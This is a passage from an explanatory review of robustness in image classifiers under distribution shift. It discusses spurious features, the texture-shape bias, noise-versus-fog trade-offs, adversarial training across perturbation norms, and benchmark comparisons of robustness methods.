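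A second theorem allows the features in A to change somewhat. Any event defined by these features that has probability of at least ε in the test data must have had at least r times that probability in training. With r = 0.1, the learner needs a little over ten times as many examples. The theorem does not cover severe diversity shift, where a relevant feature mostly takes values that never occurred in training, because no positive r satisfies the condition.

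The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. If someone describes the same data with different measurements, a rule that used one feature may need many. Aaronson and colleagues remove this dependence for linear changes of description by extending the result to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features. In general, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to n instead of log n.

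### When the sparsest rule is the spurious one

Suppose a dataset records each digit's colour and three yes-or-no measurements of its shape. The correct label is 1 if at least two of the measurements are "yes". In training, the digits labelled 1 are all red, the others are all green, and there are equally many of each. The correct rule uses three features, but a rule that uses only one, colour, also fits the training data perfectly.

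A learner that prefers the sparsest rule will choose colour. If the digits it is later used on have random colours, the colour rule is right 50% of the time, while the shape rule is still right every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose condition fails because the joint distribution of colour and shape has changed. But a user can't easily detect that failure. Half of the digits are red both before and after the shift, so checking only colour, the one feature the chosen rule uses, wouldn't reveal the shift. To detect it, the user would also have to know which features the correct rule uses.

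Aaronson and colleagues also tried a preference for sparse rules on census data from 2024, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on people in California and tested on people in Texas, with 711 columns of data, most of them not normally used for this task. Their method was logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two income classes.

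| Features used (average) | Held-out people in California | People in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas was highest with about 102 features and fell by more than nine points with 702, while accuracy in California hardly changed. Around the peak, the models began to use features whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theory, but Aaronson and colleagues call it only an association because they compared features one at a time and don't know the correct rule.

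The number of features is probably not the whole explanation. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% as the number of features rose from 672 to 702, so the weaker penalty may also have hurt accuracy by allowing larger weights. A user without labels from Texas could have chosen the setting with the highest accuracy in California, which used about 449 features and scored 86.2% in Texas, only 0.6 points below the best.

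### Changing a bias from texture to shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported an early experiment on changing a network's bias, in this case a preference that nobody had chosen. They tested many researchers' belief that convolutional networks recognised objects by their shape, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

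When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Four standard networks trained on ImageNet chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues then kept the architecture but changed the training data, repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept the object's outline but made its texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the texture bias had come largely from the training data. Texture is often enough to classify ordinary photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to use it as a shortcut.

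Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2% for the network trained on repainted pictures, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. In tests with 16 broad categories, however, the network trained on repainted pictures did better under almost every distortion, including noise and changes of contrast, although it had trained on none of them. It did worse only under blur. Geirhos and colleagues think this is because the paintings contained too much fine detail, which made the network rely on sharp edges. The result is a strict trade-off, since a single change of training data improved accuracy on some test distributions and reduced it on others.

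Training on both ordinary and repainted pictures gave a better balance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 74.6%, and rose to 76.7% after further training on ImageNet alone. On a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, training on both lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3, with strong improvements on 13 of them, including three kinds of blur. Much of the trade-off therefore came from using only repainted pictures.

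The experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that a designer can measure a bias and change it. Their conclusion that adding repainted pictures improves robustness in a very general way is too strong, because Taori and colleagues later found that robustness to artificial corruptions is weak evidence of robustness on newly collected photographs. Researchers are still looking for other ways to change biases, and *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to induce a shape bias through the architecture.

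### A bet that can be checked

Critics can object that fitting a bias to one shift depends on guessing the shift correctly. For example, a designer who expects upside-down pages may build in invariance to half turns, but then get mostly upright 6s and 9s. The model would then do worse than one trained in the ordinary way, because a half turn makes a 6 look like a 9.

Supporters can reply that ordinary training also relies on assumptions, but leaves them unstated. ImageNet networks relied on texture for years before Geirhos and colleagues measured it. An explicit assumption is easier to test. Someone who plans to build in rotation symmetry can list the digits that rotation turns into each other, calculate the 10% minimum error before training, and then drop the half turn or restrict it to the early layers. Wang and colleagues recommend their bounds for this kind of model selection, although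 they acknowledge that the calculation requires knowing how often each input occurs.

Such checks work best where data already exist. A designer can learn from labelled digits that 6 and 9 conflict, but not from labelled upright pictures what an upside-down picture will mean. A designer who has stated the assumption at least knows which examples to collect. In the colour example, a few dozen labelled digits in new colours would expose the colour rule, and the designer could then remove colour from the features and retrain.

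## Whether robustness to one perturbation costs robustness to another

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on repainted photographs, it became better at recognising noisy pictures but worse at recognising blurred ones. Artificial perturbations such as noise and blur are well suited to testing for strict trade-offs, because an experimenter can apply many of them to the same test pictures and compare the same two networks on each.

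### Noise, fog and contrast

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared three networks on CIFAR-10 in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained one normally, one on images with random noise added to every pixel, and one adversarially. They tested all three on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

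| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
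| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on shot noise by about 25 points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. These differences are probably far larger than the variation between training runs.

The evidence that adversarial training reduces robustness to other perturbations is more mixed. It lowered scores on unaltered pictures by 9 points, so the 5-point drop on contrast may just reflect a worse network overall. Only the 17-point drop on fog is clearly larger than that overall decline.

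Whether adversarial training helped on average depends on how the average is calculated. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose by almost 4 points, but the mean corruption error, which Yin and colleagues also report, got worse. This measure divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. It is 100 for ordinary training, 98 for training with noise and 108 for adversarial training. The ordinary network's error on brightened pictures is only 5%, so the increase to 13% with adversarial training counts heavily.

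The result for noise also held on ImageNet. Training a ResNet-50 with noise raised its accuracy on noisy pictures from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by only 2 points. The ImageNet comparison did not include an adversarially trained network.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves rise and fall once or twice across the whole picture and capture gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and are needed for fine textures, such as fur, and for sharp edges.

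Most of the energy in natural images is at low frequencies. Random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequency components, few of which are low-frequency. In a 32×32 image, the nine lowest of the 1,024 components receive less than 1% of the noise energy. Noise therefore has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do.

Yin and colleagues placed the other corruptions on this scale by subtracting each original picture from its corrupted version and calculating the frequencies of the difference. Many blurs mostly change high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change low ones. Losing contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the difference is a fainter negative of the picture and, like the picture, is concentrated at low frequencies.

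The proposed mechanism is that noise in the training images makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and depend more on low frequencies. This would help when a corruption affects fine detail, but hurt when fog alters the low frequencies.

Another possible explanation for the contrast results is that a network which has learned to treat faint variations as noise also ignores the faint outlines in a low-contrast picture, whatever their frequency.

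### Testing networks one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues tested their account by adding single waves to pictures. If X is the original picture and U_ij is a wave of unit size with frequency (i, j), the altered picture is

X + r v U_ij

where v sets the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random. They repeated this for every frequency and plotted the error rates as a heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

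Yin and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 images perturbed at different frequencies. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones. In another test, the perturbation was random noise of a fixed total size, limited to certain frequencies. With only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks. With high-frequency noise, those two did much better.

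They also filtered the input to control directly what a network could use. Removing high frequencies lowered accuracy on fog and contrast and raised it on noise and blur. On ImageNet, removing the very lowest frequencies reversed the trade-off. Compared with the ordinary network, accuracy rose to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast but fell to 39.8% on noise. The reversal was less complete on CIFAR-10, where removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy on every corruption, though more on high-frequency ones.

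### Training on low frequencies did not repair the loss

Even if dependence on low frequencies causes the loss on fog, training with low-frequency noise does not necessarily prevent it. Yin and colleagues added "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency, to the training pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% for the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% for the heaviest, although the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves.

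Two corruptions can have the same frequencies and still require a network to handle them differently. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images contain so much of their information in the low frequencies.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, had more success with a different low-frequency change. They fine-tuned a network on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with altered contrast. The network improved on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise, but got worse on blur. Its error on unaltered pictures stayed at 11.8%. Changing the contrast probably worked better than adding fog noise because it leaves the picture's pattern intact, while fog noise covers it with an unrelated one.

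The frequency account therefore predicts well what training with noise will damage, but it is little help in finding a way to repair that damage.

### Robustness to several worst-case changes

The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C don't depend on the network being tested, whereas adversarial perturbations are the worst small changes for a particular network. They measure how small a change can turn the network's correct answers into errors. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, points out that random noise usually has to be much larger than a worst-case change to cause an error.

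A "small" perturbation can be defined in several ways. An L∞ limit restricts how much any one pixel can change, so every pixel may change a little. An L1 limit restricts the sum of all the changes, so a few pixels may change a lot. An L2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of squared changes and falls in between.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to L∞-bounded perturbations can conflict with robustness to L1-bounded ones. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. The sum of thousands of weak features can be very informative about the label, even though each one reveals almost nothing.

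Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02. The theorem concerns an L∞ limit of 2η = 0.04 and an L1 limit of 2.

| Rule | No perturbation | Worst case, L∞ limit of 0.04 | Worst case, L1 limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Add up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Changing every feature by 0.04 reverses the sign of each weak feature's average but can't change the sign of the strong feature. A total change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum of 10,000 weak features.

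No classifier can avoid this trade-off. If a perturbation within the L∞ limit reverses the weak features of an example with label +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak features point to −1. If a perturbation within the L1 limit reverses the strong feature of an example with label −1, the result has exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish the two cases, and any label it gives is wrong for one of them. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two kinds of perturbation, which is no better than always giving the same label.

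The theorem depends on the size of the perturbation limits as well as their kind. With an L∞ limit of 0.01 in the same example, the weak-feature rule would still be right 84% of the time in the worst case, and 97.6% of the time under the L1 limit. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is far simpler than real data.

A similar result has been proved for L∞ limits combined with small rotations and shifts of the picture. A spatial change can move the strong feature to another position, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. A rule that ignores every position the strong feature could move to is robust to spatial changes, but it can use only the weak features. The lower bound on the average error approaches 50% as the number of possible positions grows.

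### The measured cost

To measure the trade-off in real networks, Tramèr and Boneh trained some CIFAR-10 networks against one type of perturbation and others against two. L∞ perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, while L1 perturbations could change the whole picture by at most 2,000 levels in total. One of their methods for training against both types uses whichever perturbation is worse for each picture.

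| Training | Average accuracy under the two types | Accuracy when the worse type applies to each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Against L∞ only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Against both | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Best possible if there were no trade-off | 68.6% | 66.2% |

The last row combines the accuracies of the two specialised networks, each under its own type of perturbation. The network trained against both types scored about 5 points below that combined accuracy. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found that training for robustness to several types usually added 5 to 10 points of error compared with specialised training.

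This result is milder than the one for noise and fog. The network trained only against L∞ perturbations was more accurate than the ordinary network under both L∞ and L1 perturbations. It scored 71.0% under L∞ perturbations and about 19% under L1 perturbations, where the ordinary network scored 0%. The trade-off appears only when the L∞-trained network is the baseline, because training against L1 perturbations as well raises L1 accuracy but somewhat lowers L∞ accuracy.

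The training method may also cause some of this loss of robustness. The networks trained against both types reached 100% accuracy on perturbed training pictures, so they were less robust only on new pictures. When Tramèr and Boneh combined L∞ perturbations with rotations, the rotated CIFAR-10 pictures had black areas at the edges. A simple program could detect these areas and send each picture to the right specialised network, which would remove the loss of robustness on average. Their jointly trained network did not learn to do this.

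On MNIST, training against L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations together gave only 52% accuracy. Adversarial training finds perturbations by following the gradient, which measures how the error changes as each pixel changes. The network had learned to cut off small pixel values, which made the gradient zero for many pixels. Training therefore missed harmful L1 and L2 perturbations, and the network looked more robust than it was until Tramèr and Boneh tested it with methods that don't use the gradient.

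Robustness to each type of perturbation separately does not ensure robustness to combinations of them. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations and rotations scored 65.7% when either could occur, but 56.0% when weaker versions of both could occur together.

### Adversarial training and spurious features

Adversarial training can also change how much a model relies on spurious features, which matters for correlation shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, study this in linear regression. The outcome depends only on core features, but spurious features correlate with them. If θ is the list of weights and ε is the limit on the perturbation, the worst-case loss is

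E[(|Y − prediction| + ε‖θ‖)²]

The size ‖θ‖ is the largest absolute weight for an L1 limit, the square root of the sum of squared weights for an L2 limit, and the sum of the absolute weights for an L∞ limit. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that are small by the measure corresponding to the limit used.

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two are almost always equal. A rule can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or split that weight between them.

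| Weights (core, spurious) | Size, L1 limit | Size, L2 limit | Size, L∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.17 (spurious feature three times as large) | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Under an L1 or L2 limit, dividing the weight among more features reduces the harm a perturbation can do, because the perturbation must be spread over all of them. Under an L∞ limit, every feature can change by the full amount at once, so dividing the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious feature has a larger scale, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.5 had before, and a change of fixed size does less harm.

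Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. They then used random changes to break the correlations and compared two adversarially trained models, one of which could use only core features. The model that used all the features was consistently more sensitive to the changes.

The image experiments compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones, all trained on ImageNet. Ten of the adversarially trained networks used L2 limits on perturbation size and ten used L∞ limits. One test, ImageNet-9, places objects on new backgrounds taken from either the same class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network relies on backgrounds. This difference was larger than for ordinary training in nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks. In one L2 network, random backgrounds removed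 18.9% of the accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design.

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gave similar results. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird's usual habitat. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten networks adversarially trained on L2 perturbations had a larger accuracy gap than ordinarily trained networks, as did six of the ten trained on L∞ perturbations.

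Accuracy on photographs of household objects (ObjectNet) also fell by more than the networks' lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark, fell only in proportion to the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces robustness to natural shifts only when those shifts break spurious correlations. This conclusion is too strong, because ObjectNet changes viewpoints and rotations as well as backgrounds, and gains on noise could offset losses on fog in the ImageNet-C average.

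The tests that swap backgrounds are better evidence because they leave the object unchanged. They support the prediction well for L2 limits. The results for L∞ limits are mixed, as one would expect if the effect depends on the scale of the features.

Moayeri and colleagues added a slight red or green tint to CIFAR-10 pictures so that the colour partly predicted the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under adversarial perturbations, provided this relationship also held in the test pictures. A spurious feature can therefore improve adversarial robustness, which makes it harder to also gain robustness to shifts that change how the feature relates to the class.

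### Varied augmentation as a remedy

Training with one kind of noise teaches a network to ignore one kind of information. Training with more varied image changes might avoid this. To test the idea, Yin and colleagues used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast changes because these also occur in the benchmark.

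On CIFAR-10-C, AutoAugment raised accuracy to 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 78.3% on shot noise. Compared with ordinary training, it lost accuracy only on pixelation, by 2.5 points. On ImageNet it lost accuracy only on zoom blur, by 2.7 points. So a model can become more robust to noise without the large losses on fog and contrast. But training with noise still gave 92.3% on shot noise, 14 points more than AutoAugment.

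Yin and colleagues also trained networks on a dozen corruptions at once and tested each network on one left out of its training. Accuracy on the missing corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of 13 cases. The exception was brightness, where accuracy fell by less than a point. Some of these tests were easy, since a network trained on speckle noise will probably cope with shot noise. Accuracy on fog, which resembles fewer of the other corruptions in the benchmark, improved by only 0.6 points.

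AugMix, a later method, applies several random chains of transformations to a picture and blends the results with each other and then with the original. It also penalises the network for giving different predictions for the original and altered versions. In figures that Saikia and colleagues collected for ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 65.3, and error on unaltered photographs from 23.9% to 22.5%. The corruption errors are relative to those of AlexNet, an older network. Some of AugMix's transformations adjust contrast, as does one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so part of the gain may come from training on changes similar to those in the test.

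Adding specialised training to AugMix can bring back the frequency trade-off. When Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned an AugMix network with noise and blur, its average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 32.5%, but it got worse on low-frequency corruptions, and its error on unaltered images rose from 11.8% to 13.2%.

They averaged the predictions of two networks. They trained one for high-frequency corruptions, using noise, blur and a penalty that smooths the first layer's output, and the other with changes of contrast. The pair had an error of 25.9% on corrupted pictures and 11.7% on unaltered ones. Two networks each trained on all these augmentations had errors of 29.0% and 11.0%, so specialisation reduced error on corrupted pictures but slightly increased it on unaltered ones. On road scenes in real fog, rain, sandstorms and snow, a similarly specialised pair had an average error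 of 14.5%, compared with 16.2% for two similar networks without the specialised training.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, instead added single waves of random frequency to the transformations in AugMix. The table gives error rates averaged over four training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100-C |
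|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| Waves only | 6.3% | 18.1% | 27.8% | 46.4% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 36.3% |
| AugMix and waves | 5.2% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 34.8% |

Adding waves to AugMix training reduced average error on CIFAR-10 images with an added wave from 28% to 9%, and error for the most harmful wave from 83% to 15%. Under the strongest CIFAR-100-C corruptions, the combined method improved accuracy by more than ten points on several kinds of noise and digital distortion, but reduced it on contrast and impulse noise. The trade-off was therefore smaller but still present, although the combined method did far better overall than ordinary training.

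Training on a mixture of augmentations doesn't guarantee that a network becomes more robust to every perturbation. Yin and colleagues found that networks trained with AutoAugment were less robust than ordinarily trained ones to perturbations at some frequencies. They advise researchers to check whether a method introduces new weaknesses.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is less direct. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, on either blurred or noisy pictures. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the changes were random, not worst-case. Fine-tuning on strong blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed accuracy on noisy or unaltered ones. Fine-tuning on noise had little effect on accuracy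 on blurred or unaltered pictures.

The trade-off between noise and fog may still exist, because Gao and colleagues did not test fog or contrast, where the earlier losses occurred. They call blur a low-frequency corruption, but in the analysis by Yin and colleagues blur, like noise, mostly changes high frequencies. With 1,000 test pictures, Gao and colleagues could also have missed a loss of a point or two. The fine-tuning used only 10,000 pictures and at most ten passes through them, so it may have changed the network too little to cause much loss.

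The older pattern recurs in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), which introduces a training curriculum modelled on how human vision develops. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet-18 trained this way did better than one trained normally on most corruptions, including noise, snow, frost and several blurs, but worse on brightness and contrast.

Results for larger models concern overall robustness more than the trade-off. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and changes of brightness or contrast. The models were generally not robust. They report that fine-tuning improved robustness without reducing the models' ordinary performance, but this doesn't settle whether gains under one edit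 cause losses under another.

Models that process both images and text are more robust to begin with. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many of the common corruptions found in web-scale training data, although noise, blur and snow affect them more. Training with noise may reduce accuracy on fog less in a model that already handles fog well, but testing this would require comparing two versions of the same large model, with and without the extra training, on each corruption separately, which is not routinely done. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) found that evaluations of defences for vision models concentrate on a limited range of attacks, so a defence could make a model worse under other changes without this being measured.

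## Comparisons of many methods across several kinds of shift

The experiments on noise, fog and adversarial perturbations mostly compare a few networks. Other researchers have compared many methods under several kinds of shift, and their conclusions differ. Ye and colleagues found no algorithm that beat ERM both on datasets dominated by diversity shift and on those dominated by correlation shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues trained over 100,000 models for *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) and concluded that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others.

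### Measuring diversity and correlation shift

To sort datasets into two groups, Ye and colleagues needed a measure of each shift. Let z be the value of a feature that does not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. S is the set of values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

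diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. For a feature with only a few values, such as red and green, the integrals become sums.

Suppose red and green digits are equally common, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test data. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, for a total change of 1.6. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × 2 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, and the diversity shift is zero. If 30% of the test digits then become blue, the diversity shift rises to 0.15 and the correlation shift falls to 0.67, because red and green digits now make up less of the test data. The two measures cannot add up to more than 1, so no dataset can score highly on both.

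Because the features of a photograph aren't listed in the data, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a labelled picture came from the training or the test data, and used the network's internal features as z. On digits with a correlation shift of 0.8, this method estimated the shift as 0.67. The method requires labelled pictures from the test distribution.

Most existing datasets had mainly one kind of shift. PACS and OfficeHome (objects in several styles), Terra Incognita (pictures from wildlife cameras) and Camelyon17 had mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a modified version of CelebA (faces) and NICO (animals and vehicles) had mainly correlation shift.

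### How much depends on Colored MNIST

Ye and colleagues tested ERM and 15 other algorithms on these seven datasets. An algorithm scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below, and 0 otherwise. Each algorithm's ranking score for a group of datasets was the sum of its scores on those datasets.

| Method | Diversity shift, average accuracy | Diversity shift, ranking score | Correlation shift, average accuracy | Correlation shift, ranking score | Correlation shift without Colored MNIST, average accuracy |
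|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% | 0 | 79.7% |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 71.7% | +1 | 79.4% |
| Worst-group training | 68.9% | −1 | 63.7% | +1 | 79.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.3% | −1 | 73.0% | 0 | 79.4% |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 68.5% | −1 | 77.5% |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 62.9% | −1 | 80.1% |

MMD penalises differences between domains in the distribution of the network's internal features. RSC switches off the features that the network relies on most during training, so that it has to learn others. (The published average for RSC under correlation shift is 61.4%, but the three accuracies behind it average 62.9%.)

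VREx's whole lead over ERM under correlation shift comes from Colored MNIST, where it scored 56.3% and ERM 29.9%. VREx scored 87.3% on CelebA and 71.5% on NICO, against 87.2% and 72.1% for ERM. It is therefore a less clear case than it looks of a method that helps under one kind of shift and slightly hurts under the other. The positive ranking scores of both VREx and worst-group training also come only from Colored MNIST. That dataset is synthetic, with an extreme reversal of colour, and Ye and colleagues used a much simpler network on it.

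Without Colored MNIST, RSC has a higher average accuracy than ERM in both groups. Its lead under correlation shift is less than half a point, while the error bar for ERM on NICO alone is 1.6 points, so this is hardly evidence that RSC works under both shifts. But the finding that no algorithm beat ERM on both groups therefore depends, at least for average accuracy, on this one dataset.

Judged by ranking scores, MMD is more robust than ERM to diversity shift but less robust to correlation shift, while averages show the reverse. Under diversity shift, MMD beat ERM by half a point or less on three datasets and lost by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. The ranking score gives each of these wins and losses the same weight, so MMD has one of the best ranking scores despite a lower average than ERM. Under correlation shift, it gained 20.8 points over ERM on Colored MNIST but lost 1.2 on CelebA and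 3.2 on NICO, so its average is higher than ERM's and its ranking score is lower.

Ye and colleagues caution that the ranking score does not establish that one algorithm is definitely better than another, and they leave open whether some algorithm could do well under both kinds of shift.

### The best method changes with the dataset

Wiles and colleagues avoided some of these problems by creating several shifts from the same datasets. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, and found that the best method depended on both the dataset and the kind of shift. When the test data contained unseen values, pretraining did best on the four datasets of simple objects. On Camelyon17, the best method was either augmentation or DANN, which trains a network's features so that a second network cannot tell which domain a picture came from. On iWildCam, another collection of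 wildlife photographs, a vision transformer and, surprisingly, a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images did best.

The best choice of method therefore depends on which property changes, as well as on the kind of shift. Randomly altering the colours of training pictures, known as colour jitter, was essential on Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured blocks, but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. Colour jitter is a general-purpose technique, and colour changes that imitate the differences in staining between hospitals can still help on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues think that an augmentation helps when it resembles how the data vary, and may otherwise waste some of the network's capacity.

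The choice of label can determine whether a shift is a problem. In dSprites, a collection of simple coloured shapes, the methods performed poorly at recognising shapes in unseen colours. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label and left some shapes out of training, every method generalised perfectly. Both are diversity shifts on the same kind of picture, but a network can recognise red without using any information about shape.

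These are mostly rank reversals, which can occur even when both methods beat ordinary training. They are therefore compatible with the conclusion of Jeon and colleagues, who also list the success of augmentation and pretraining as a point on which the two studies agree.

### Why gains carry over between shifts

Jeon and colleagues used the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues defined and added combinations of them. For example, in one training set the colour of an object predicts its shape, and one background colour is missing. They tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test distributions, 165 of which came from five controlled datasets, whose pictures are labelled for properties such as colour, lighting or hairstyle. The table shows average accuracy over the controlled datasets, with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

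| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 62.43% | 81.53% |
| AutoAugment | 69.65% | 85.85% |
| RandAugment (random transformations) | 71.47% | 85.28% |
| L2D (learned changes of style) | 66.42% | 82.63% |
| Worst-group training | 63.26% | 81.23% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 59.83% | 80.27% |
| PnD (detects and removes spurious correlations) | 68.15% | 77.67% |

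AutoAugment's lead of more than four points is well outside the margins of error, which are between 0.5 and 0.8 points for most of the pretrained models. The 1.3-point loss for invariant risk minimisation is less certain. Jeon and colleagues tested 16 training methods as well as different architectures. With pretraining, only six of the methods beat the ordinary ResNet18 on average. Their conclusion that benefits carry over therefore fits augmentation and a few other methods better than the specialised remedies.

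The augmentation methods also raised accuracy when there was no shift. This suggests that much of their benefit comes from better learning in general, which would also explain why they help under every shift. The training sets were very small, which leaves a lot of room for such gains. Shapes3D had only 65 training pictures for the correlation shift, and DeepFashion, a dataset of clothes, had about 100 for each shift. With so few examples, a network has trouble learning what the shapes look like, even without a shift in their colours. Jeon and colleagues found a similar overall trend when they doubled and tripled the training data for two of the datasets, but most of the training sets still had fewer than 1,000 pictures.

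The design of the test data also makes it more likely that a method that helps under one shift will help under the others. In the controlled datasets, every value of every property is equally common in the test data, and none of them predicts the label. Ignoring colour and using shape is therefore the right policy under all three shifts, and any method that makes a network rely less on colour and more on shape should help with all of them. Wiles and colleagues used test data of the same kind.

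Neither study could therefore have detected some of the most likely trade-offs. For example, ignoring colour could do harm when colour predicts the label better after the shift than before, and relying on shape could do harm when the test pictures are blurred. Jeon and colleagues name the uniform test distribution as a limitation of their framework.

### What the averages hide

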